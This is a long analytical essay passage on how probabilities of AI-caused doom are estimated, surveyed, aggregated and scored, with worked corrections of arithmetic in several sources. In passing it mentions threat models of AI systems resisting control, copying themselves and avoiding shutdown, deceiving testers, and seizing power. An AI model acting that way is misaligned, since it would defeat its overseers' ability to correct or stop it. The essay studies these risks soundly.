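*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) instead describes four ways humanity might survive. In the first, the science proves too difficult and AI never becomes extremely powerful. In the second, humanity bans the research. In the third, powerful AI arrives, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity. In the fourth, people can reliably detect and disable any powerful system that would destroy humanity.

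They treat these as four layers of protection, so humanity is destroyed only if every one of them fails. To get a p(doom), they multiply the four chances of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier layers have already failed. Their examples are imaginary people with different opinions:

| Imaginary forecaster | Science too hard | Ban | Safe goals | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
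| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The middle four columns give the chance that each layer works. The strong optimist's figure for destruction is 6,561 times lower than the pessimist's, although their figures for each layer differ only by a factor of nine. (Cappelen and colleagues describe this as a gap in the chance of *survival*, but those chances are 99.99% and 34%, which differ by less than a factor of three.) Cappelen and colleagues also consider someone who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working, and they report a p(doom) of 24% to 81%. The lower end should be 32%, since 24% is the result for five layers instead of four.

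They conclude that the risk is at least 5%, because they see serious problems with every survival story. Too much money and talent is going into AI to count on the science stalling, and a ban would need the agreement of countries and companies that are racing each other. AI systems may compete with people for resources or resist human control. Oversight would have to become more reliable as the systems became more powerful. Even if there is an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful, the chance of surviving if it does must be at least 75% to keep the risk from exceeding 5%.

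This shifts the burden of explanation to people who dismiss AI risk. They often point out that every doom scenario is speculative, and Cappelen and colleagues make them say which survival story they believe. The problem with multiplying remains, though, because destruction still requires all four layers to fail. Adding a fifth layer with a 50% chance of working would halve everyone's p(doom). Leaving out a way to survive therefore makes Cappelen and colleagues' estimate too high, whereas leaving out a way to be destroyed makes Carlsmith's too low.

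Their 5% isn't the same as Carlsmith's 5% either, because they consider the next few thousand years and he stops at 2070. A technical barrier that lasted until 2070 would prevent the catastrophe he describes, but it would barely count as a survival story for them. They also count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as doom, but not the mere loss of political control to AI.

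### A calculation anyone can check

In June 2025 a blogger who had debated Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, published an unusually detailed calculation of his own probability of doom. Shapira says that people who don't believe in doom must choose from a list of claims, and the blogger gave each claim a probability. For example, he gave 15% to AGI not arriving by 2040, 30% to intelligence leading to moral goodness, 20% to developers being able to catch and stop a dangerous AI, 50% to AI not trying to conquer the universe, and 20% to researchers being able to align superintelligence. He admitted that several of these numbers came from "vibes".

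Using a flowchart of these claims, he calculated a 30.63% chance of doom by 2040. Multiplying the probabilities along the main route, where AI is misaligned and seizes control, gives only about 18%. Most of the rest presumably comes from a second route, where AI does what its builders want but things still go badly. He gave this a 20% chance if alignment succeeded. Critics of Carlsmith's method would want this second route included.

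He then adjusted the result for three pieces of outside evidence. He multiplied it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom have failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters mostly expect humanity to be fine, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments didn't seem worried enough to stop. That brought 30.63% down to 2.76%.

This last part is mistaken because he multiplies a probability by three numbers he calls Bayes factors, which should multiply the odds instead. A Bayes factor measures how much more likely the evidence is if one thing is true than if another is. A 30.63% chance is odds of about 0.44 to 1. Multiplying by all three factors gives odds of about 0.04 to 1, which is a probability of 3.8%. The difference is small here, but it is larger for people who start higher. Someone who started at 90% would end up at about 45% by the correct method and at 8% by his.

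A reader pointed out that the three adjustments matter more than the long chain of claims before them. The correct method confirms this, giving an answer of about 17% without the factor for superforecasters. Their view came from a study that had deliberately recruited forecasters sceptical of AI risk, so it was weaker evidence than the estimator thought. The factors also overlap, because superforecasters have presumably already considered that earlier predictions of doom were wrong. The factor for developers looks weaker now that Hubinger and others at Anthropic have spoken publicly about the danger.

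Readers can raise all these objections because he showed how he reached his figure. He also said that he had believed the risk was between 1% and 5% before he started, and warned readers to be suspicious when someone's calculation confirms what they already thought.

### Working backwards from a figure

One can also start with a p(doom) and look for steps that would produce it. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) set out scenarios for a world with AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The values they give the steps illustrate publicly stated figures and did not come from asking experts about each step, so the values can't independently support those figures.

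Breaking a figure into steps can still show what it commits someone to. Suppose two people both put p(doom) at 10%. The first gives an 80% chance that such AI arrives, a 50% chance that it is misaligned if it does, and a 25% chance that misaligned AI causes extinction. The second gives 40%, 50% and 50% for the same steps. Their totals match because the second person thinks the AI is less likely to arrive but misaligned AI is more likely to cause extinction. If the AI arrives, the first person's p(doom) should rise to 12.5% and the second's to 25%.

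Growiec and Prettner expect AI to take over the most important decisions in almost any case, because companies that wait for slow human approval will lose to companies that don't. They don't count takeover by itself as doom, since in their best scenario a benevolent AI runs a fully automated economy for people's benefit. Working backwards from a catastrophe therefore leads to the step they think matters most, which is whether people align the AI before it takes over. Some ways of losing power could leave people well off, which may help explain why the superforecasters gave only 40% to Carlsmith's last premise.

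### Allowing for a flawed argument

Every calculation so far gives the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Ord and colleagues give a formula for including the chance that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The total risk is the sum of two parts. The first is the argument's estimate of the risk, multiplied by the chance that the argument is right. The second is the risk if the argument is wrong, multiplied by the chance that it is wrong. In the paper's example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The reader's total should be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

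Serious flaws are common enough in published research to matter. One statistical model suggests that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. A study of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. An argument can fail because of its underlying theory, the model built from that theory or the arithmetic. The wrong lower end in *AI Survival Stories* and the blogger's misuse of Bayes factors are errors of arithmetic. For AI, the theory and the model are probably a bigger worry than the arithmetic.

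Suppose someone uses a model to estimate the risk from AI and gets one in a million. She thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and a 5% risk of catastrophe if it is. Her total should be 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.05%. This is 500 times the model's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. To get a total near one in a million, she would need to be extraordinarily sure of the model or have a separate reason to think the risk is tiny.

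Allowing for the chance that a model is wrong also lowers very high figures. If a model gives a 99% risk but has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 10% if it is wrong, the total is 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 72%. That is still alarming, but far from certain. Someone who holds to a figure like Yampolskiy's 99.99% has to be almost certain that the argument is sound, or expect doom for other reasons even if it isn't.

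The hardest number to find is the risk if the argument is wrong. It can't be worked out from the argument, which doesn't cover those cases. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly say that any forecast that allows for error must therefore be partly a guess. In the low example, changing this risk from 5% to 0.1% cuts the total from about 0.05% to about 0.001%. But ignoring the possibility of error means assuming that the argument can't be wrong, which is usually a worse guess.

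A second argument can reduce the uncertainty if it is independent of the first. If each of two independent arguments has a 10% chance of being flawed, there is a 1% chance that both are. Carlsmith based both the six-premise and three-premise versions of his argument on the same picture of how AI would behave, so they aren't independent. An estimate from someone who started with different assumptions would be a better check, even if it were less detailed.

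## Collecting figures from experts and forecasters

Researchers can collect estimates from many people instead of relying on one person's calculation. Published medians for AI range from about 0.1% to about 50%, and much of that variation comes from differences in whom the organisers invited and what they asked.

### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the best-known surveys. Its *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The group writes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. These researchers know how to build AI systems, but most don't specialise in the dangers.

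Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the October 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some of the 2,778 respondents how likely it is that progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had no deadline or condition. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for its own survey.

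AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the results, says the group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. This time the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

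Hanania gives the quartiles of this round as 1%, 10% and 25%, with some answers as high as 100%. This fits Portfolio's figures, in which 51% of respondents across three versions of the question gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. "Experts say 10%" is a poor summary, because about half of them gave either at most 1% or at least 25%.

The mean is higher than the median because answers can't go below zero but can go far above 10%. One researcher who answers 90% adds as much to the total as ninety who answer 1%. The median is the middle researcher's answer. The mean suits a reader who has no idea which respondents to trust and so should weight every answer equally.

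Comparisons between survey rounds also depend on whether people use the mean or the median. Between 2023 and 2024 the median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. The median can double without a broad shift in opinion because respondents favor round numbers, so it tends to sit at 5% or 10% and jump from one to the other when a few people change their answers. If two in every hundred of the 2024 respondents had written 5% instead of 10%, the median across the three versions would have been below 10%.

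### How the question and the guest list move the answer

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some of the other respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median was 10%, twice the median for the broad question. One person couldn't consistently hold both estimates, because the broad event includes the narrow one. Mentioning a cause presumably made the disaster easier to imagine.

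The effect on dates is even larger. In the published version of the 2023 results, Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every possible task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated only by 2116, although the two milestones sound nearly the same. The 2024 round had a similar gap, with 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Combining a survey's date for advanced AI with a survey's estimate of the risk given advanced AI therefore makes sense only if both use the same definition.

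Some surveys ask about concerns instead of probabilities. Portfolio mentions a study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers named their main concern about AI in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. Someone can put extinction at 10% and still worry more from day to day about fake videos, so the 3% figure doesn't show that researchers dismiss the danger, though newspapers could use it that way. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

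Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited didn't reply, which could bias the results. Researchers who put the risk at 10% or more made up 51% of the replies. If they were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up only about 34% of those invited. In 2023, Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about traits they could look up for people who didn't reply, but worry about AI isn't one of those traits.

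The figures could also be biased downward. AI Impacts thinks its survey under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. If Hubinger and Marks describe their colleagues accurately, including more of these researchers would raise the figures.

Self-selected audiences give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people attending a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median in the 40–60% band before it began. The organisers had changed the question's wording slightly and offered ranges instead of asking for a number, but the main reason is surely that people who spend an evening on AI extinction tend to be worried about it already. Before a 2026 summit on existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by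 2100. Many of them know the subject far better than the average conference author does. They also chose their careers partly because they thought the risk was high, so it is very hard to separate the effect of expertise on their estimates from the effect of selection.

### A tournament between experts and superforecasters

Survey respondents answer alone, and nobody asks them to defend their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to forecast better, demanded more of participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other dangers, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

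Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's reasoning. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

The organisers paid for accuracy on questions that would soon have answers. For events in 2100, they instead asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded good predictions. They also offered money for persuasive written arguments. Rewarding people for predicting one another gives them a reason to understand the other side, but it can't show whether either side is right, because someone who accurately predicts a shared mistake is still rewarded.

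The AI experts' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The organisers counted a fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction.

The medians differ eightfold, but estimates within each group differ far more. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero answer, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the 29 AI experts who answered gave estimates spread between one in a thousand and near certainty. The extreme estimates may not reflect much thought. One participant later complained that only about a third of his group had joined the discussion, and another remembered people giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which cannot be right.

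People without forecasting practice gave very different estimates depending on how they were asked to answer. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked another sample for odds and showed them examples of very unlikely events, the median was roughly a million times lower. Someone who answers "1%" may therefore mean only "very unlikely".

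Few participants changed their minds much, despite months of discussion and payments for persuading others. This was surprising because people who share their evidence and reason well should move closer to agreement. One possible explanation is that the participants never properly engaged with each other. The institute brought back a smaller group to test this explanation.

### Why the two sides stayed apart

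In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute asked both groups to find the questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds.

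Neither group moved substantially towards the other. One of the best questions they found for narrowing their disagreement was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected that learning the answer to a top question like this would narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point. If they were right, most of the gap will remain in 2030.

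The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including big falls in population and very low well-being. So despite the sceptics' 0.12% figure, most of them didn't think AI was harmless. They expected the worst of it to come more slowly or to stop short of catastrophe this century.

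Severin Field, then a fellow at a Cambridge research programme on AI risk, investigated a simpler explanation, that unconcerned experts don't know the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), he emailed a survey to 1,090 people. Most had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Of the 111 who answered, about two-thirds were academics and roughly ten were safety researchers, most of whom had come through the same fellowship. Despite the paper's title, respondents rated their agreement with statements instead of giving a p(doom).

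They also rated how well they knew certain terms. One was "scalable oversight", which means ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Among people who knew it well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Another term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. People who knew it were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

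Field exaggerates how little his respondents knew. He writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew the concept at least fairly well. Others had heard of it and knew a little about it.

His results could mean that learning about safety makes people worry, but they fit equally well if worried people go and read about safety. The terms come from authors who think the danger is serious, so knowing them is partly a sign of which authors someone reads.

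Including safety researchers also complicates the comparison. About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well, and four of them thought we can always switch AI off. If the 26 included all ten or so safety researchers and none of them agreed, which is plausible given their average rating, then four of the other sixteen did. That is 25%, which would shrink the gap with the less informed group from 26 percentage points to 16. A good part of the original gap may therefore come from about ten people who took up safety work because they were already worried.

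Field ran one experiment that could separate cause from effect. He randomly assigned people to read a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future account by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary *Wired* article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the test could have missed a small or moderate effect. Five minutes of reading also teaches people little.

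The sceptics in the institute's follow-up spent two months with well-informed opponents and still answered 0.12%. Unfamiliarity with the subject therefore doesn't explain their low estimate, though it may explain why a busy conference author shows little concern.

### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now uses its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to ask the same people new questions every few months. The panel includes experts (computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers), superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked them how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers under two assumptions, slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Insider.gr's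 *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians without either assumption.

The 2022 tournament had asked about the same event, so the two can stand side by side.

| Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026 panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
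| Superforecasters, 2026 panel | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, 2026 panel, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026 panel, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The tournament's AI experts were a small group, and many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI. The panel's experts are a broader group, so the difference between the two groups' figures doesn't show that experts have become less worried since 2022. The change among superforecasters is more interesting, because their figure for 2030 rose tenfold even though the time remaining had nearly halved. However, they weren't all the same people both times either.

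Rapid progress here means AI that matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, while slow progress leaves AI as a capable assistant. The experts' figure is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. This doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk fivefold, because a world where AI stalls when the methods stop working may differ in many ways from one where governments hold it back.

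A reader also can't easily work out how likely the panel thinks rapid progress is. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, pointed out that panelists forecast what percentage of the panel will choose each scenario as the best match in December 2030. A panelist who is certain that 30% will choose "rapid" should answer 30%, but that doesn't mean they think rapid progress has a 30% chance of happening.

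The panel also forecast a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62%, and the public 35%. Superforecasters thus thought this event more likely than experts did, but they gave the larger catastrophe less than half the probability that experts gave it. Dividing each group's median for the catastrophe by its median for the smaller event is crude, but it suggests that if the smaller event happens, experts see roughly a one in 30 chance of the catastrophe as well, and superforecasters roughly one in 80. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises also disagreed with him about the step from serious accident to catastrophe.

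Newspaper headlines use "catastrophe" for both sizes of event. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Hurricane Katrina, which did more than $100 billion of damage, would meet that definition. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe within five years. This doesn't conflict with the panel's 0.3% for 2030, because a software failure that caused more than $100 billion in losses would count in this study but not in the panel's.

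### AI models as forecasters

On 11 September 2026, three days after Coxon resigned, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a series of risk forecasts made by AI models. According to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), several leading models each search the web, read what they find, and submit probabilities with a short explanation and their main sources. The institute repeats this every week and combines the answers. It also asks how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

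Harford reports that the models put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The human panel's figures were similar, at 0.3% and 2%, but Harford gives only upper limits for the models, so the exact difference is unclear.

The institute argues for using models on the grounds that they are cheap, don't get tired and now come near superforecasters' accuracy on ForecastBench, its test of forecasts about events whose outcomes are soon known. Accuracy on such events may not carry over to forecasting extinction, and this doubt applies equally to models and people. The models also draw on what humans have published on the question, so AIRO may partly be repeating the panel's opinion.

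*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives a reason to suspect this. It reports that 241 models from 33 developers, each asked AI Impacts' question five times, gave an answer of about 10%, the same as the median of the human researchers in December 2024. The models may have reached that figure by reasoning. But they learned from text in which "10%" is by now the most familiar answer, so they could also have been repeating what they had read.

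In a sentence about how widely forecasts vary, the institute's launch post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), contrasts its experts' figures with Amodei's 25%. The post calls this the chance of human extinction, but Amodei was giving the chance that things go "really, really badly". Professional forecasters made this mistake, and a model that searches the web can pick it up from them.

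AIRO's more promising feature is that it also covers smaller disasters, down to a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of losses, according to Harford. A forecaster who gives chances for dozens of these over the next few years will get a useful grade, while one who says 2% for a billion deaths by 2050 probably never will. Anyone who badly underestimates the smaller disasters deserves less trust about the large ones.

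Some of the human panel's forecasts will soon be testable in the same way. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cybercrime in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expects $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. A total of $50 billion would suggest that the experts are underestimating how quickly AI helps criminals or overestimating how quickly everyone else adapts.

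Going from there to extinction is harder, because fraud and an AI takeover have much less in common than small and large asteroids do. Years of fraud could teach us hardly anything about whether AI systems will try to seize power. The most useful small events are steps toward the large one, such as a system resisting shutdown. The institute has looked for these by interviewing 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters. Eight superforecasters judged the resulting questions and rated those due to be settled in 2030, on average, nine times as informative about extinction by 2100 as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

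Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel and considers it extremely valuable, although he and Kapoor have just republished their critique of extinction forecasts as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. These positions are consistent because he and Kapoor object to forecasts of existential catastrophe, while most of the panel's questions are about things that people will be able to check.

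### When averaging helps

Averaging works because errors can cancel. Suppose a hundred people each estimate something with a typical error of ten percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average has a typical error of only one point. In general, if *s* is the typical error of one person, *n* the number of people and *r* the correlation between any two people's errors, then:

typical error of the average = s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

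With a correlation of 0.5, the hundred people's average is off by about 7.1 points instead of one. Asking a million people barely improves on that, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share. So if most of the 241 models learned from the same internet, their answers are much weaker evidence than 241 independent answers would be.

Human forecasters share errors too. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts underestimated it less. Mostly, only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly. Averaging the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts would therefore still have underestimated progress. The panel's experts gave higher probabilities of catastrophe for faster progress, so if they are still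 underestimating its speed, their overall figures for catastrophe are probably too low.

Averaging also can't remove each person's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all its questions, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. The other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty, and a single median doesn't show how large either one is.

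Even when errors are independent, the average can be wrong because people know different things. Suppose two analysts both start from a 10% chance of doom, or odds of 1 to 9, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that multiplies those odds by four. Each now estimates 31%, so their average is also 31%. But someone who had both pieces of evidence should multiply the odds by four twice, which gives 16 to 9, or 64%. The analysts would get a better estimate by sharing their evidence than by averaging their conclusions.

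The method of averaging matters most when answers are far apart. Six members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) gave 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35% for AI in a list of possible precursors of existential catastrophe. Their mean is 17.3% and their median is 13%. The group published 9.7% and called it the geometric mean of the probabilities, but that mean, the sixth root of the product of the six numbers, is 8.7%. The 9.7% figure is the geometric mean of the odds, converted back into a probability. The same six answers can therefore be summarized as about 9% or 17%, depending on how much weight the very low answers deserve.

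*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* compares several published aggregates and finds that some differ by more than a factor of ten. Its author decided to trust his own estimates instead. He puts the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 50%, but calls that figure poorly thought out.

An average is hardest to justify for the 22 people in the institute's follow-up, who were split into two camps of eleven. The median of the whole group falls in the gap between the camps, and inviting two more people from one side would move it into that side's range. Averaging the camps' medians of 20% and 0.12% gives about 10%, which is close to neither, though it looks like a moderate view. That average makes sense only for an outsider who thinks each camp is equally likely to be right, and she can't find the right weights by polling more people. If she gives the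 worried camp a 10% chance of being right, her figure is 2.1%, and if she gives it 90%, her figure is 18%.

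## Judging whether a stated figure is supported

An outsider choosing between 20% and 0.12% needs to know whether either figure is supported. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither is. They published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024 and reissued it in October 2026 because p(doom) was influencing policy more than ever and, in their view, no more rigorously than before. A reader can accept some premises of their argument and reject others.

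### The case against using the figures

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts what people may do has to explain why, and that if its reason is a forecaster's probability, the forecaster must first explain how they got it. Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't owe anyone an explanation, because anyone can ignore the odds. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Much of the burden would fall on the companies and users who benefit from these models, and they could fairly ask what the government knows about the future that they don't.

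This premise is narrow, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to researchers making such forecasts or to companies using them in their own decisions. They ask for reasons, which may or may not include a number. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, which makes a similar attack on p(doom), points out that governments pay for pandemic preparedness without first agreeing on the probability of the next pandemic. So someone could accept that no figure for AI extinction has proper support and still think the reasons for worry justify, say, compulsory tests of whether a system can escape its developers' control.

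The next premise is that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right. She can point to past cases, derive the figure from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement because of her record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither past cases nor theory can support a figure for AI, because nothing similar enough has happened before and nobody has a theory that yields a number.

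The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the explanations that participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave for their answers, and found the same kind of speculation that ordinary people engage in. In one scenario, an AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipes out humanity. In another, AI looks for resources in space, so people on Earth have less to fear. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch any more credible than anyone else's.

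This criticism is less fair to Carlsmith. He also relied on judgement, but he gave his reasons for each step, so a reader who thinks companies would catch a deceptive system in testing can see exactly where she disagrees with him. Reasons like these can make a risk of a few percent more plausible than one in a million, even if they can't show that it is 5% rather than 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor make little allowance for this kind of partial support.

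If a forecaster has been right about hundreds of other things, people may have grounds to trust her about AI even if she can't give good reasons for her estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record doesn't justify that trust either, and one of their arguments is mathematical.

### What a track record can show

People grade a forecaster's record with a scoring rule, a formula that scores probability forecasts once the outcomes are known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so closer to zero is better. The same forecast scores −0.36 if it rains and −1.20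 if it doesn't. Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they believe.

A forecaster's record has to include everything she forecast. Harford tells of Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods, borrowed from Isaac Newton, didn't work especially well. Babson succeeded anyway by advertising the forecasts that came true.

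Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G. F knows the true probability of every event she forecasts and reports it. G also knows the true probabilities but never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one in a million chance. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that she would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates rare risks.

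Those numbers are so large because F and G forecast *different* events. Nobody can score well on a question with a true chance near 50%, and G might happen to get fewer of those. F's real advantage is tiny compared with the variation in scores that this luck causes.

In most forecasting contests, though, people answer the same questions. F and G then give identical answers whenever the true chance is 1% or more, so 99% of the questions cancel out exactly. Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out this case, but the calculation is short. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01 and *p* for an event's true probability. For events with *p* below ε, G gains ln(ε/*p*) on F if the event happens, and F gains about ε − *p* on G if it doesn't. Averaged over all questions, including those where the two agree:

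mean gap ≈ ∫₀^ε [(ε − p) − p ln(ε/p)] dp = ε²/2 − ε²/4 = ε²/4

variance of the gap ≈ ∫₀^ε p [ln(ε/p)]² dp = ε²/4

Each comes to 0.000025. After N questions, F's expected lead is N × ε²/4, with a standard deviation of √(N × ε²/4). She has about a 95% chance of being ahead once the lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which gives:

N ≈ 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000

So about 100,000 questions are enough, a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's figure. If every question concerns an event with a true chance below 1%, all of them are useful, and the formula becomes 1.645² × 4/ε, or about 1,000 questions. With the Brier score, the numbers are slightly lower, roughly 80,000 and 800. These figures are approximate because they assume that the events are independent and because the 1.645 comes from a bell curve, which is a rough fit when only about five of the thousand rare events would happen.

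A simpler test needs only one forecaster. If G says 1% about 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, he has probably been exaggerating, because the chance of that is only about 5% if his figures were right (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Lower figures need more forecasts to check. For someone who says 0.01%, the same test would take about 30,000 forecasts with no events. A forecaster's record can therefore show that 1% was too high when the true chance was one in a million, but it can hardly show that one in a million was too high when the true chance was one in ten million.

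Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules push forecasts upward, but they overstate the effect. Someone who says 0% about an event that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no later forecast can offset, whereas saying 1% about something that never happens worsens the score only slightly. They infer that an uncertain forecaster should report the higher end of her range. She should instead report the mean, as a footnote to their own essay correctly states. Suppose she thinks the true risk of some disaster is equally likely to be 1%, 0.01% or one in a million. Her middle value is 0.01%, but the mean is 0.34%. The mean is the correct figure to bet at because she thinks there is one chance in three that the risk is a full 1%, and reporting 1% would not improve her expected score under either scoring rule.

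Skill at forecasting ordinary rare events may not carry over to extinction. If the thousand questions are about bank failures, coups and volcanic eruptions, a forecaster could do well by looking up how often each has happened, but she can't do that for AI takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trusting her forecast of AI takeover because of her record to believing an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Cosmos Institute adds that superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with short deadlines, similar past events and regular feedback, all of which questions about extinction lack.

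A bad forecasting record is probably more informative than a good one for judging an extinction estimate. If someone habitually says 1% about things that happen one time in 10,000, people should discount her 1% for extinction, because the habit probably comes from how she handles small numbers. A forecaster with an excellent record has avoided that mistake but may still have no idea what a superintelligent system would do.

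### Scoring forecasters against each other

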